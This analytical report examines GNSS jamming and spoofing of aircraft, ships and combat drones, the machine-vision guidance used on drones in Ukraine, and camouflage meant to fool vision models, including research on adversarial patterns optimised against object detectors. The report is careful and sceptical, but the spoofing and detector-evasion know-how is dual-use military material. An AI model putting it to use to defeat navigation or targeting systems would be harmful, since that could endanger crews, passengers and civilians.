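The spoofing that airliners encounter usually moves the reported position abruptly, often to another city, whereas the takeovers in the Texas experiments were gradual. Every receiver in range picks up the same false track, and the signals do not have to look natural. University of Texas researchers quoted in The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025) found that counterfeit signals near conflict zones can be up to 500 times stronger than real ones.

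Jamming can largely replace the careful signal alignment used in the experiments. Once a receiver has lost the real satellites, it has to search for signals again and may lock onto the false ones. This method is cruder, but the whole operation can be more elaborate than anything the Texas team attempted. The interference around Kaliningrad covers a large area, affects several satellite systems and has gone on for months.

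The Stanford data reveal abrupt spoofing much better than gradual takeovers, since a takeover that kept the reported speed and altitude plausible would cause no jump to detect. Finding few gradual takeovers in the data is therefore weak evidence that few have happened. The nearest thing to a field example comes from shipping. Hunt, in *GPS jamming is emerging as an increasingly prevalent — and troubling — weapon*, cites a Royal Institute of Navigation report for the claim that pirates have manipulated GPS to lead cargo ships into ambushes, but she names no ship or date.

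### Ships in the Gulf in 2026

The largest recent disruption at sea began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Hunt reports that within a day, ships in the region appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Lloyd's List Intelligence, a maritime data company, logged 1,735 interference events on 655 vessels by 3 March. Events typically lasted three to four hours, so affected ships averaged about eight to eleven hours of interference in those first days. Daily events rose from 350 to 672.

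Windward, another shipping intelligence company, counted more than 1,100 affected ships on the first day. The two companies evidently define an affected ship differently, so their figures should not be combined. Windward also found 21 new clusters of jammed ships on the first day and 38 a day later.

The interference slowed traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, and according to Windward it made some tankers turn back or stop broadcasting. Traffic then fell almost to nothing, but by that time ships were under attack and insurers were withdrawing cover. The interference therefore explains only part of the collapse, and how large a part is unknown.

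Later data on aircraft suggest that interference in the region had not ended by the autumn. The Emirates ranked second on EASA's list for the week to 25 November but did not appear on its list for the previous 30 days. Interference there may have intensified again only recently, or the data may have been incomplete. Tehran and Baghdad appeared on both lists.

### How one false position spreads

Many aircraft systems use GNSS position and time, so one false signal can cause several apparently unrelated faults. The map display may shift, and one airline pilot told Hunt that an aircraft could appear up to a mile from its real path. A false time can disrupt text messages between pilots and controllers, because that link depends on GPS time.

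The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground. If spoofing places the aircraft among mountains, the system may issue a pull-up warning while the aircraft is cruising safely. IATA's automatically collected data contain 15,023 terrain warnings during cruise between January 2023 and September 2024, more than triple the earlier level by IATA's measure. Some of these warnings may have had causes other than spoofing.

 

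It is more dangerous when the system fails to warn the crew of a mountain ahead, which may happen if the false position is over flat ground or sea. EASA also asks airlines to report sudden steep climbs by crews responding to a false warning, because an unexpected climb can bring an aircraft close to others. Crews used to false warnings may react more slowly to a real one.

ADS-B broadcasts an aircraft's false position to controllers and other traffic. IATA lists the loss of the onboard collision-avoidance system as another possible consequence. At sea, AIS exists largely to prevent collisions, but one ship's false position can mislead a nearby ship whose own GNSS works. Faragher points out that the same error could affect the distress beacons sailors wear and send rescuers to the wrong place.

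Many aircraft combine GNSS with backup inertial sensors, which estimate position from the aircraft's own motion, but EASA warns that spoofing can still distort the combined position. The FusionRipper attack on self-driving cars exploited a similar dependence on GNSS, though with far more precise timing.

The effects can also outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often needed more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner at cruising speed covers about 450 kilometres in 30 minutes.

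### How crews cope

A crew that suspects interference can check its position against ground radio beacons, inertial sensors or the view outside, and can ask a controller for headings. Many airports have an instrument landing system, which guides landing aircraft along a radio beam from the ground and does not need GNSS. As a backup for controllers, IATA recommends ground-based software that warns them when an aircraft is too low, using the altitude the aircraft measures from air pressure.

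EASA says that aircraft can operate safely without GNSS, although with less resilience. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, written for EASA's community of flight operators, Franklin (2026) explains that the aircraft remains fully controllable but the crew's workload rises, often before they know whether their own equipment is at fault. EASA's July 2026 bulletin added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use in these situations.

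Some backups to satellite navigation are getting weaker. The Irish Times notes that ground beacons have been disappearing, partly because satellite navigation was so reliable. Ships' crews can navigate by radar, landmarks and the stars, but Hunt reports that younger mariners are often less familiar with these methods.

Accident figures suggest that airline crews have coped well so far. IATA counted 51 airline accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, and attributed none of them to interference in its summary. GPS losses were recorded at a rate of 57.1 per 1,000 flights, so even if interference had caused every accident, there would have been at most about one accident for every 43,000 losses. The two rates come from different sets of flights, so this is only a rough ceiling. Airlines based in the Middle East and North Africa, where interference is especially common, had one accident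 that year, in which an aircraft ran off a runway.

### The New Mexico crash

IATA's count covers commercial aircraft with a certified maximum take-off weight of at least 5,700 kilograms. It would therefore leave out the lighter Beech King Air C90 that crashed in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 while the US military was jamming GPS nearby. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* gives the sequence of events.

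The air ambulance left Roswell at about 23:52 with two pilots and two flight nurses to collect a patient in Ruidoso. The crew's briefing included a notice that GPS might be unavailable. At 00:00 a controller told them they were 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) too high. The pilot replied that they were correcting their altitude, had lost GPS and needed a heading. The controller turned them north to line up for an approach, and the crew asked to use the instrument landing system instead of GPS. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one of them had trouble identifying a ground beacon.

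At about 00:05 the control centre contacted the military to stop the jamming, and the aircraft's broadcasts soon returned to normal. At 00:08 the crew said they could see Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them for a visual approach. The sky was clear but there was no moonlight, and the Capitan Mountains stood between the aircraft and the airport. At about 00:10 the centre told the military it could resume jamming. Gaps reappeared in the broadcasts, and the aircraft began to descend. Five minutes later it hit the mountains about 70 metres below a radio station on the summit. All four people on board died.

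The preliminary report does not give a cause. Jamming may have distracted the crew or left them without a terrain display when they needed it, but they had also chosen a visual approach over dark mountains, which is hazardous even with GPS working. A separate tracking device on board reported GPS positions throughout the flight, so the report does not establish what the cockpit instruments were receiving at the end.

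UT Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) says that the board has for the first time found that GPS jamming was a factor, but the preliminary report makes no such finding. In August, Walsh's *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (2026) reported that investigators were still examining whether the exercise had contributed.

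According to the Texas laboratory, some tests at White Sands use false satellite signals, and the army placed powerful GPS jammers along the edge of the range to drown them out before they could mislead civil aircraft. This reflects a judgement that a crew is safer with no position than with a false one. Similarly, according to a paper for a 2024 ICAO conference, spoofing frequently affects flight safety more than jamming does.

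The jamming was part of an exercise, so the crash would not count as a field attack even if investigators eventually blamed it on the loss of GPS. It would still be important evidence about the effects of jamming.

### Collisions and groundings at sea

The evidence about ships is no more conclusive. In June 2025 two oil tankers, the Adalynn and the Front Eagle, collided off the United Arab Emirates during widespread interference.

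Faragher and Michelle Wiese Bockmann, an analyst at Windward, told Hunt that interference was thought to have contributed to the collision. The Front Eagle's operator called it a "navigational" incident. These are opinions from experts and an interested party, and Hunt cites no finding by accident investigators.

The grounding of the Royal Majesty makes such an accident plausible, but it began with a loose cable, not interference.

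### What changes without a crew

Most of an airliner's protections against a false position depend on people. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin issued after the New Mexico crash, advises pilots to cross-check their position, look outside and ask controllers for help. It also warns that interference may disable a drone's autonomous navigation, obstacle avoidance and geofencing, the software that keeps it inside a permitted area.

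Without GNSS, a drone may also be unable to return home, which is its usual response when the control link fails. If jamming blocks both GNSS and the link, the operator cannot control the drone and it loses this fallback. The low accident rate among airliners is therefore no reason to expect drones to cope equally well with the same interference.

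## Attack drones under jamming in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are flown by a pilot on the ground several kilometres away, who can steer only while the radio works. Russia and Ukraine both jam heavily, so the war has produced a lot of evidence about how jamming affects uncrewed vehicles. Most of that evidence comes from people who are fighting the war or selling equipment for it.

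### What a drone loses when jamming starts

An attack drone may depend on GNSS radio signals for its position and on a radio link that carries commands from its pilot and video back.

The most common attack drone at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. If jamming drowns out the commands, the pilot can no longer steer, and if it drowns out the video, the pilot can't see where the drone is going. GNSS jamming makes little difference to the cheapest FPV drones. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served six months on a Ukrainian drone team, explains in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that Ukraine's have no GPS receiver, to save money.

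Long-range drones depend more on GNSS. The Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed-136, flies hundreds of kilometres, and without GNSS or a substitute, its position estimate gets worse the further it flies.

A drone's response to losing a signal depends on its programming. An officer whose unit jams Russian drones on their way to Kyiv told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026, *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*) that some keep flying, while others turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit has used this response to keep drones circling until they ran out of fuel.

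### Hit rates

In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to between 30% and 50%, and could be as low as 10% for new pilots. The official named jamming as the main problem. The Reuters story, which The Christian Science Monitor published that November as *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, includes no earlier rate or explanation of how hits were counted.

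Jajcay tracked the outcomes of one team's drone flights in late 2024 and early 2025. In 43% of flights, the drone reached the right target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, and unannounced jamming by Ukraine's own side another 3%. Interference from other drones ruined at least 3%, and in about 10% the drone hit the target but the charge did not explode. Other causes, such as dead batteries and collisions with trees, account for the remaining roughly 10%.

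Jamming therefore caused about 60% of this team's failures (34 of 57), which supports the official's account. But even if the jammed flights had succeeded as often as the others, the hit rate would have been only about 65% (43 / (100 − 34)).

The 43% hit rate excludes requests that the team turned down because of weather, faulty equipment or known interference. When Jajcay included these, the success rate dropped to between 20% and 30%, which implies that the team declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests. Most flights attacked targets that another weapon had already hit. Such targets are probably easier to hit than a moving vehicle, so 43% may overstate the drones' hit rate against moving vehicles.

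Operators gave lower figures to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, for its March 2025 report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

| Who supplied the figure | Hit rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots | Most FPV units |
| Jajcay, late 2024 to early 2025 | 43% of flights, 20–30% of requested missions | One team in the Donbas |
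| Operators interviewed by CSIS, published in March 2025 | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Small, cheap FPV drones |

These figures are fairly close for competent pilots, but only Jajcay defines a hit and breaks down the failures. No comparable figure for 2026 seems to be public.

### False positions for long-range weapons

Ukraine spoofs Russian long-range weapons with a system named Lima. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation, summarised a New York Times article about Lima in *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026). According to the summary, Lima both jams and spoofs GNSS and is apparently effective against many Russian weapons. Ukraine has turned to electronic warfare because it is severely short of conventional air defences, according to Ilie's *Cum au ajuns rachetele rusești să confunde Kievul cu Lima*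 (2026). A unit called Night Watch also uses Lima against ballistic missiles, according to an October Wall Street Journal report cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (2026).

Lima is about 12,000 kilometres from Kyiv, so a spoofed position there is an abrupt jump, like those airliners experience. Navigation software that accepted the jump would steer the drone the wrong way. If the software rejected it, the spoofing would have the same effect as jamming.

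Published numbers don't show how often either happens. Ukraine's Air Force said on 30 September that it had shot down or jammed 84% of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds, but that figure doesn't separate the two (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026). RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimates that around 10% of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets, but this reflects all of Russia's air defences, not just jamming (Militarnyi, *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*).

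There seems to be no public count of the weapons Lima has spoofed and no public independent test of the system. The false airliner tracks confirm that someone is transmitting false positions, but not that any drone has followed one. The officer Laichter and Moroziuk interviewed showed them maps on which Russian drones began avoiding the area after the unit deployed its equipment. The maps suggest that jamming changed Russian routes, but the unit itself supplied them.

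Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president, said on 2 December that electronic warfare cannot bring down a Shahed drone or direct it to a particular area (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026). He said Kyiv had one system to stop Shaheds from finding targets by GPS and another to block radio control, so the drones were relying on onboard guidance and hitting the city more or less at random.

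That day, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people, injuring 47, and damaging four apartment buildings, the opera house and the German embassy. If Beskrestnov is right, the jamming worked as intended and the drones still caused great harm in different places. But he inferred this from the pattern of the strikes, and inaccurate drones or a deliberate attack on the whole city could produce a similar pattern.

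Spoofers can also imitate the pilot. For a time, the officer's unit could send drones a false command that made them disconnect from their pilots and fall. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that every such advantage is temporary because the other side eventually finds a countermeasure.

### Protecting the radio link, or doing without it

One response to jamming was to make the radio link harder to block. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, describes a shift from analogue links to digital ones that keep changing frequency. Drones also began using a much wider range of frequencies, and jammers along the front still do not cover all of it.

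Better antennas help, within limits. One operator told Molloy that modified antennas and signal boosters let a commercial drone fly 15 kilometres out and back instead of three, but only when there was no jamming. Some GNSS antennas can reduce reception from the direction of a jammer, but this works less well when the jamming is very strong or comes from many directions.

Fibre-optic drones send video and receive commands through a thin glass cable that they unwind as they fly, instead of by radio, so jamming cannot interrupt them. Molloy dates the first documented Russian example to March 2024 and writes that Ukraine copied it within a week. However, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Ukraine did not at first consider such drones necessary. More than a year later, it was still trying to catch up with Russian production.

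In January 2026 these drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50. The cable adds weight and can catch on trees. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, the drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot them down with shotguns. Jajcay found that a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one.

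The Atlantic Council, a think tank, believes Russian fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in Kursk unsustainable before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did, but other weapons also destroyed vehicles, so this difference does not measure the drones' effect. The evidence that Russia concentrated fibre-optic drones in Kursk comes from videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish.

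### Steering by camera

A camera can replace GNSS if the drone carries pictures of the ground it will cross. According to CSIS, Ukrainian long-range drones must cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. An onboard computer compares the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain data to work out where the drone is. A pilot still largely controls the final approach of the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries.

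Russia has adopted the same idea. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported Beskrestnov's October 2026 warning that Geran drones could navigate by stored map images, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam.

FPV drones mainly use machine vision for the last part of the flight. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and software then follows that part of the image and steers the drone towards it without further commands. The software may be needed only briefly. CSIS estimates that a portable Russian jammer protects 200 to 300 metres around a vehicle or position, and a drone flying at 60 km/h would cross 300 metres in 18 seconds.

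According to CSIS, autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, raising the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The multiplier fits only the top of the lower range:

70% / 20% = 3.5 and 80% / 20% = 4

70% / 10% = 7 and 80% / 10% = 8

The highly skilled pilots in the same study, who already hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, would improve their hit rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. The benefit therefore depends greatly on how skilled the pilots already are.

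CSIS also found that a successful attack often takes one or two of these drones instead of eight or nine. If each drone hits independently with probability p, one hit takes an average of 1/p drones. A hit rate of 70% to 80% gives about 1.3 drones per hit, and eight or nine drones per hit correspond to a rate of 11% to 13%. The drone counts are therefore consistent with the hit rates only for pilots near the bottom of the 10–20% range.

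### From trials to widespread use

In 2024 few drones had such guidance. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither side had used AI drones at scale. Both had struggled with machine vision and turned instead to fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and ready to use. After almost two years of testing, one Ukrainian manufacturer said machine vision was still "raw" and worked poorly on the small drones at the front. It normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly further.

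By July 2026, Ukraine was using AI guidance on a large scale. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates this use to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for medium-range fixed-wing drones. The fixed-wing drones began striking Russian supply convoys continually in spring 2026. Axe thinks AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described.

Both accounts can be correct, because much of the expansion may have come after June 2025. But Axe gives no hit rates, and wide use does not show how often the guidance works. An army may sensibly buy a cheap module that helps only a little. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module costs about $50 to $100, and Jajcay put the cost of a flight at about $500. If the module cost $100, raising the hit rate from 43% to about 52% would be enough to keep the cost per hit the same.

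### How far to trust the makers' figures

CSIS based its study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and military technology companies, some of which sell the guidance systems. It does not report how many flights the 70–80% success rate for guided drones is based on, or how the pilots and targets compared with those for drones without the guidance, which succeeded 10–20% of the time. If units saved their guided drones for good weather or large targets, those drones would have succeeded more often even if the guidance made no difference.

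The official who spoke to Reuters in July 2024 had already predicted a hit rate of around 80% with AI. The later estimate may be a measurement that confirmed the prediction, or it may partly repeat the prediction.

Jamming also makes results hard to check, because a pilot who loses the video cannot see whether the drone hit its target. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, which had sold more than 15,000 copies of its targeting software, told Reuters that strikes near valuable targets could not always be confirmed visually. He could say only that the software had definitely destroyed three tanks and hit many supply targets. Leaving out the unconfirmed flights could make a hit rate too high or too low, because they may have succeeded less or more often than the others.

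The definition of success differs too. Jajcay counted a hit only if the drone struck the right target and exploded. The guided drones in the CSIS study were expected to strike within a "reasonable radius", which might mean hitting a tank but not its most vulnerable part.

Jajcay's figures suggest that removing all jamming would have raised that team's hit rate from 43% to about 65%, an increase of about half, which is well short of a threefold or fourfold improvement. Guidance also compensates for unskilled pilots and for signals lost behind hills and buildings, so a rate of 70% to 80% is possible, but resistance to jamming alone would not achieve it.

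Machine vision probably helps, since both armies have kept investing in it and the mechanism is simple. The size of the improvement is much less certain. In a convincing test, the same pilots would fly guided and unguided drones in the same week, with the type chosen at random and every launch counted.

### What limits a drone that steers by camera

Jamming was a main reason for putting machine vision on attack drones. Once the software can finish the flight without radio, jamming matters less, and the camera becomes the weak point. Anything, intentional or not, that prevents a clear image of the target or the ground can make the drone miss.

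CSIS reports that night, fog, rain and snow can greatly reduce what normal and infrared cameras detect. When Jajcay served, few FPV drones had night vision, which doubled their price, and winter nights lasted 14 hours. Better guidance would not help a drone that cannot fly. The Small Wars Journal (2026) lists dust, icing, fog and cold among the conditions that still affect common FPV quadcopters.

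Low resolution limits how far away a drone can recognise objects. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a vehicle that appears 60 pixels wide at 50 metres is only 6 pixels wide at 500. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat and up to two in ideal conditions. Different cameras and drones may explain part of the disagreement. The manufacturer's statement deserves some weight because the company was admitting a limitation in its own field.

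Altitude can limit navigation by camera. Skydio, an American company whose older drones had struggled against Russian jamming, developed a newer model that uses six cameras to track its own movement. At first this worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras could not pick out enough distinct features on the ground from higher up. Skydio later extended the range to 300 metres.

Footage published in January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War reports other problems with the Lancet's automatic mode at the time. The footage does not show why the drone turned away, and there is no sign that anyone altered the vehicle or the debris to cause the error.

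Both armies also use decoys, such as inflatable tanks and fake artillery, to draw attacks away from real equipment. CSIS calls decoys one of the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition, but it also credits AI software with detecting decoys that people miss. These claims can both be true of different decoys, though the study gives no error rates. Developers have to keep retraining their models as the other side changes its methods.

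A decoy can work without exploiting a weakness specific to machine learning. If a pilot selects an inflatable tank and the software steers the drone into it, the pilot made the mistake and the software worked correctly. When a drone selects its own target, as Beskrestnov says the Shaheds over Kyiv were doing, a disguise only has to fool the model. That makes attacks on the model itself more useful, and paint and tyres on military vehicles may be early attempts at them.

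Someone designing such a disguise would normally lack the white-box access that most laboratory attacks assume. Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software so that Russia cannot easily copy it from a captured drone. But many of these companies build on publicly available vision models, which might help an attacker design a transfer attack. Frequent retraining of the drones' models could then make the disguise stop working, and its designer might not find out until a drone hit the vehicle.

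## Painted trucks and tyre-covered bombers: disguises aimed at machine vision

Russia has disguised some of its aircraft and trucks in ways that seem meant to mislead cameras and software more than people. From August 2023 its forces laid tyres on parked bombers, and from late May 2026 army trucks appeared in bold black-and-white patterns. These disguises resemble laboratory adversarial examples more closely than anything else in the field record, but there seems to be no public proof that either disguise ever made a model miss its target.

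### Tyres on bombers

A satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber with tyres on its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, an air base about 480 kilometres from Ukraine. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft. In October 2024, DroneXL described up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95s at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

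Some observers thought the tyres might give a little physical protection. Another explanation was that they changed how the aircraft appeared to an incoming weapon's sensor. Ukraine had recently acquired cruise missiles with infrared seekers, which find a target by comparing the images they capture with stored ones. When the tyres first appeared, The War Zone suggested that they might break up an aircraft's infrared signature, but said their effectiveness was unknown.

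In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above once it has tyres on its wings. Moore mentioned the tyres only as an example in a talk about AI models and data, and the quoted remarks include no error rates and no evidence about Russian intentions. The War Zone took the remarks as confirmation that Russia put tyres on its aircraft to confuse such models, but they are better evidence that tyres can confuse some models than that Russia intended this.

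Whether a tyre-covered bomber counts as an adversarial example also depends on how the weapon recognises its target. A seeker that compares the scene with a stored picture by a fixed rule contains no learned model, so the bomber would not be an adversarial example in the strict sense. The tyres could still work by making the match worse.

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* counts 117 drones launched and more than 40 aircraft struck, apparently from Ukrainian figures. Satellite photographs of one base showed seven destroyed bombers, according to an Associated Press report carried by This Is Tucson, which also says some of the aircraft in Ukraine's video of the attack had tyres on them. A spokesperson quoted by RBC-Ukraine said neither the tyres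 nor the aircraft silhouettes Russia had painted on runways had saved the real aircraft.

The attack was not a fair test of the tyres, because human operators and AI flew the drones together. An operator watching the video would easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine had also prepared its software for these particular targets, using bombers in a museum in Poltava. Judging the tyres would require data on how often drones steered by software alone hit covered and uncovered aircraft, which nobody seems to have published.

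### Stripes and swirls on trucks

On 30 May 2026, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a striped KAMAZ truck (cited in Khomenko, *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*). Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described several photographs of KAMAZ and Ural trucks. Some had roughly straight zebra stripes and others had leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres.

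The photographs came from social media, and there seems to be no public information about who ordered the paint or how many trucks have it. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) states that the Russian military developed the scheme to counter Hornet drones, but its only source for that purpose is "available information". The photographs could equally show an official trial or a few crews acting on their own.

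The Hornet is an American-made drone that Ukraine began using in spring 2026 against supply routes well behind the front. Its software can identify possible targets, which an operator then confirms or changes. Several pro-Russian bloggers also described the paint as a defence against AI-guided drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report. The timing fits this explanation, and so does the pattern, since bright stripes are a poor way to hide a truck from people.

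The stripes resemble dazzle camouflage, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Dazzle made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's speed and heading, which they needed to aim a torpedo. A drone that corrects its course all the way to the target doesn't need either estimate in advance, so dazzle's record at sea is weak evidence of whether stripes protect trucks.

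### Unfamiliar patterns and optimised patterns

Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas experiments with false GPS signals, argues in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", so they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explains in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) that Russian vehicles often have similar camouflage and markings, so a model may learn to rely on these as well as on shape. Stripes remove the familiar colours and texture but leave the cab, the wheels and the outline. The effect therefore depends on how much the model relied on colour and texture compared with shape, which the painter cannot know without testing.

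Researchers who design adversarial camouflage do test, many thousands of times. They take a detector and search for the pattern δ that solves:

minimise, over δ, the average of c(x, δ, t) across images x and viewing conditions t

Here c is the detector's confidence that the image contains the target when the target has the pattern on it. The search needs a detector to calculate c, either the one being attacked or a substitute. Painting a truck in an unfamiliar pattern needs no detector, but it does not ensure that c will fall.

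*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, shows how much a computer search can improve a camouflage pattern's ability to mislead a detector. The researchers made patterns of angular patches, like military splinter camouflage, by scattering 256 coloured points and giving each pixel roughly the colour of the nearest point. They compared random patterns with ones in which a computer had moved the points to mislead the detector YOLOv10. Both kinds had the same colours and number of patches.

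The researchers put the patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses people, reports false ones or locates them inaccurately. The detector scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with random patterns, depending on the colours, and between 0.26 and 0.29 with optimised ones. Optimisation also lowered the scores of other versions of YOLO, by 0.37 on average. But the optimised patterns largely stopped working when the researchers kept the shapes and changed the colours.

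A striped truck is more like the random patterns than the optimised ones, so we should not expect it to produce the large drop. A smaller effect is still possible, because the comparison doesn't include the detector's performance on people in ordinary clothes. The study also involved people instead of vehicles, and the researchers did not print any of the patterns.

### Ordinary camouflage as a test of unfamiliar appearance

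There seems to be no published test of the truck patterns themselves. In the nearest substitute, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested military camouflage that had not been optimised against a model. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types, then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. They also tried adding artificial images to the training data. The table gives mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

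| Training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged vehicles only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Plus images with black bars drawn across them | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Plus camouflage added by an AI image editor | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Plus camouflage from an editor adapted to real examples | 85.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Foliage and netting, which hide a vehicle's outline, lowered the score by 26 to 33 points. Multi-spectral camouflage, which mainly changes the surface and leaves the shape visible, lowered it by about 11. Paint also leaves the shape visible, so the smaller drop is probably the better guide to the effect of painted stripes. But stripes have much stronger contrast than military camouflage, so they might disrupt a detector more.

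Even 11 points may overstate the benefit to a truck. The photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, the vehicles were generally still easy to see, and the detector's main difficulty was distinguishing similar types. A drone targeting supply vehicles doesn't need to distinguish a Ural truck from a KAMAZ.

### Patterns seen from above

A drone usually sees a truck from above and from further away. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for the flat top of a vehicle, using only colours their printer could produce. They tested the decals in simulation at heights of 19 to 63 metres and compared each with an ordinary decal of the same size.

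The attack looked much weaker when compared with ordinary decals. Against four object detectors, the optimised decals succeeded in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases and the ordinary ones in 1.1% to 4.9%. Optimisation added at most 2.6 percentage points. Without such a control, researchers could mistake the effect of covering part of a vehicle for the effect of the optimised pattern.

The decals did better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image, but their success fell steeply with height. Seen from almost directly above, the decal fooled one such model 69.1% of the time at 19 to 30 metres and 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. From higher up, each pixel covers a larger area and averages out the detail.

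The same would eventually happen to stripes. Suppose a seven-metre truck has stripes 30 centimetres wide. When the truck is 60 pixels long in the image, each stripe is about 2.6 pixels wide. At ten times the distance, each stripe is only about a quarter of a pixel wide, so the stripes blend into grey. They could then change the truck's overall brightness but not break up its shape.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. It failed in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights. If the true success rate is p and the photographs are independent, the chance of 21 failures is (1 − p)²¹. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

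p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3%

This is the researchers' upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence. It is slightly above the 12.1% they found in simulation, so the test cannot show that the decal works less well in reality. The 21 pairs came from only seven poses. If photographs from the same pose always gave the same result, the limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35%.

Patterns that cover a whole vehicle have done better in physical tests, but those tests were also small. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of detectors, using a 1:18 scale model car covered in printed film. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used smaller model cars, at 1:24 scale.

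*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success with patterns projected onto plastic models 18 centimetres long. However, the test used only a few images, and in one of its two sets a vehicle counted as detected only if the detector's confidence exceeded 0.806. Some of the "hidden" vehicles scored up to about 0.71. A drone with a lower threshold might have reported them, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

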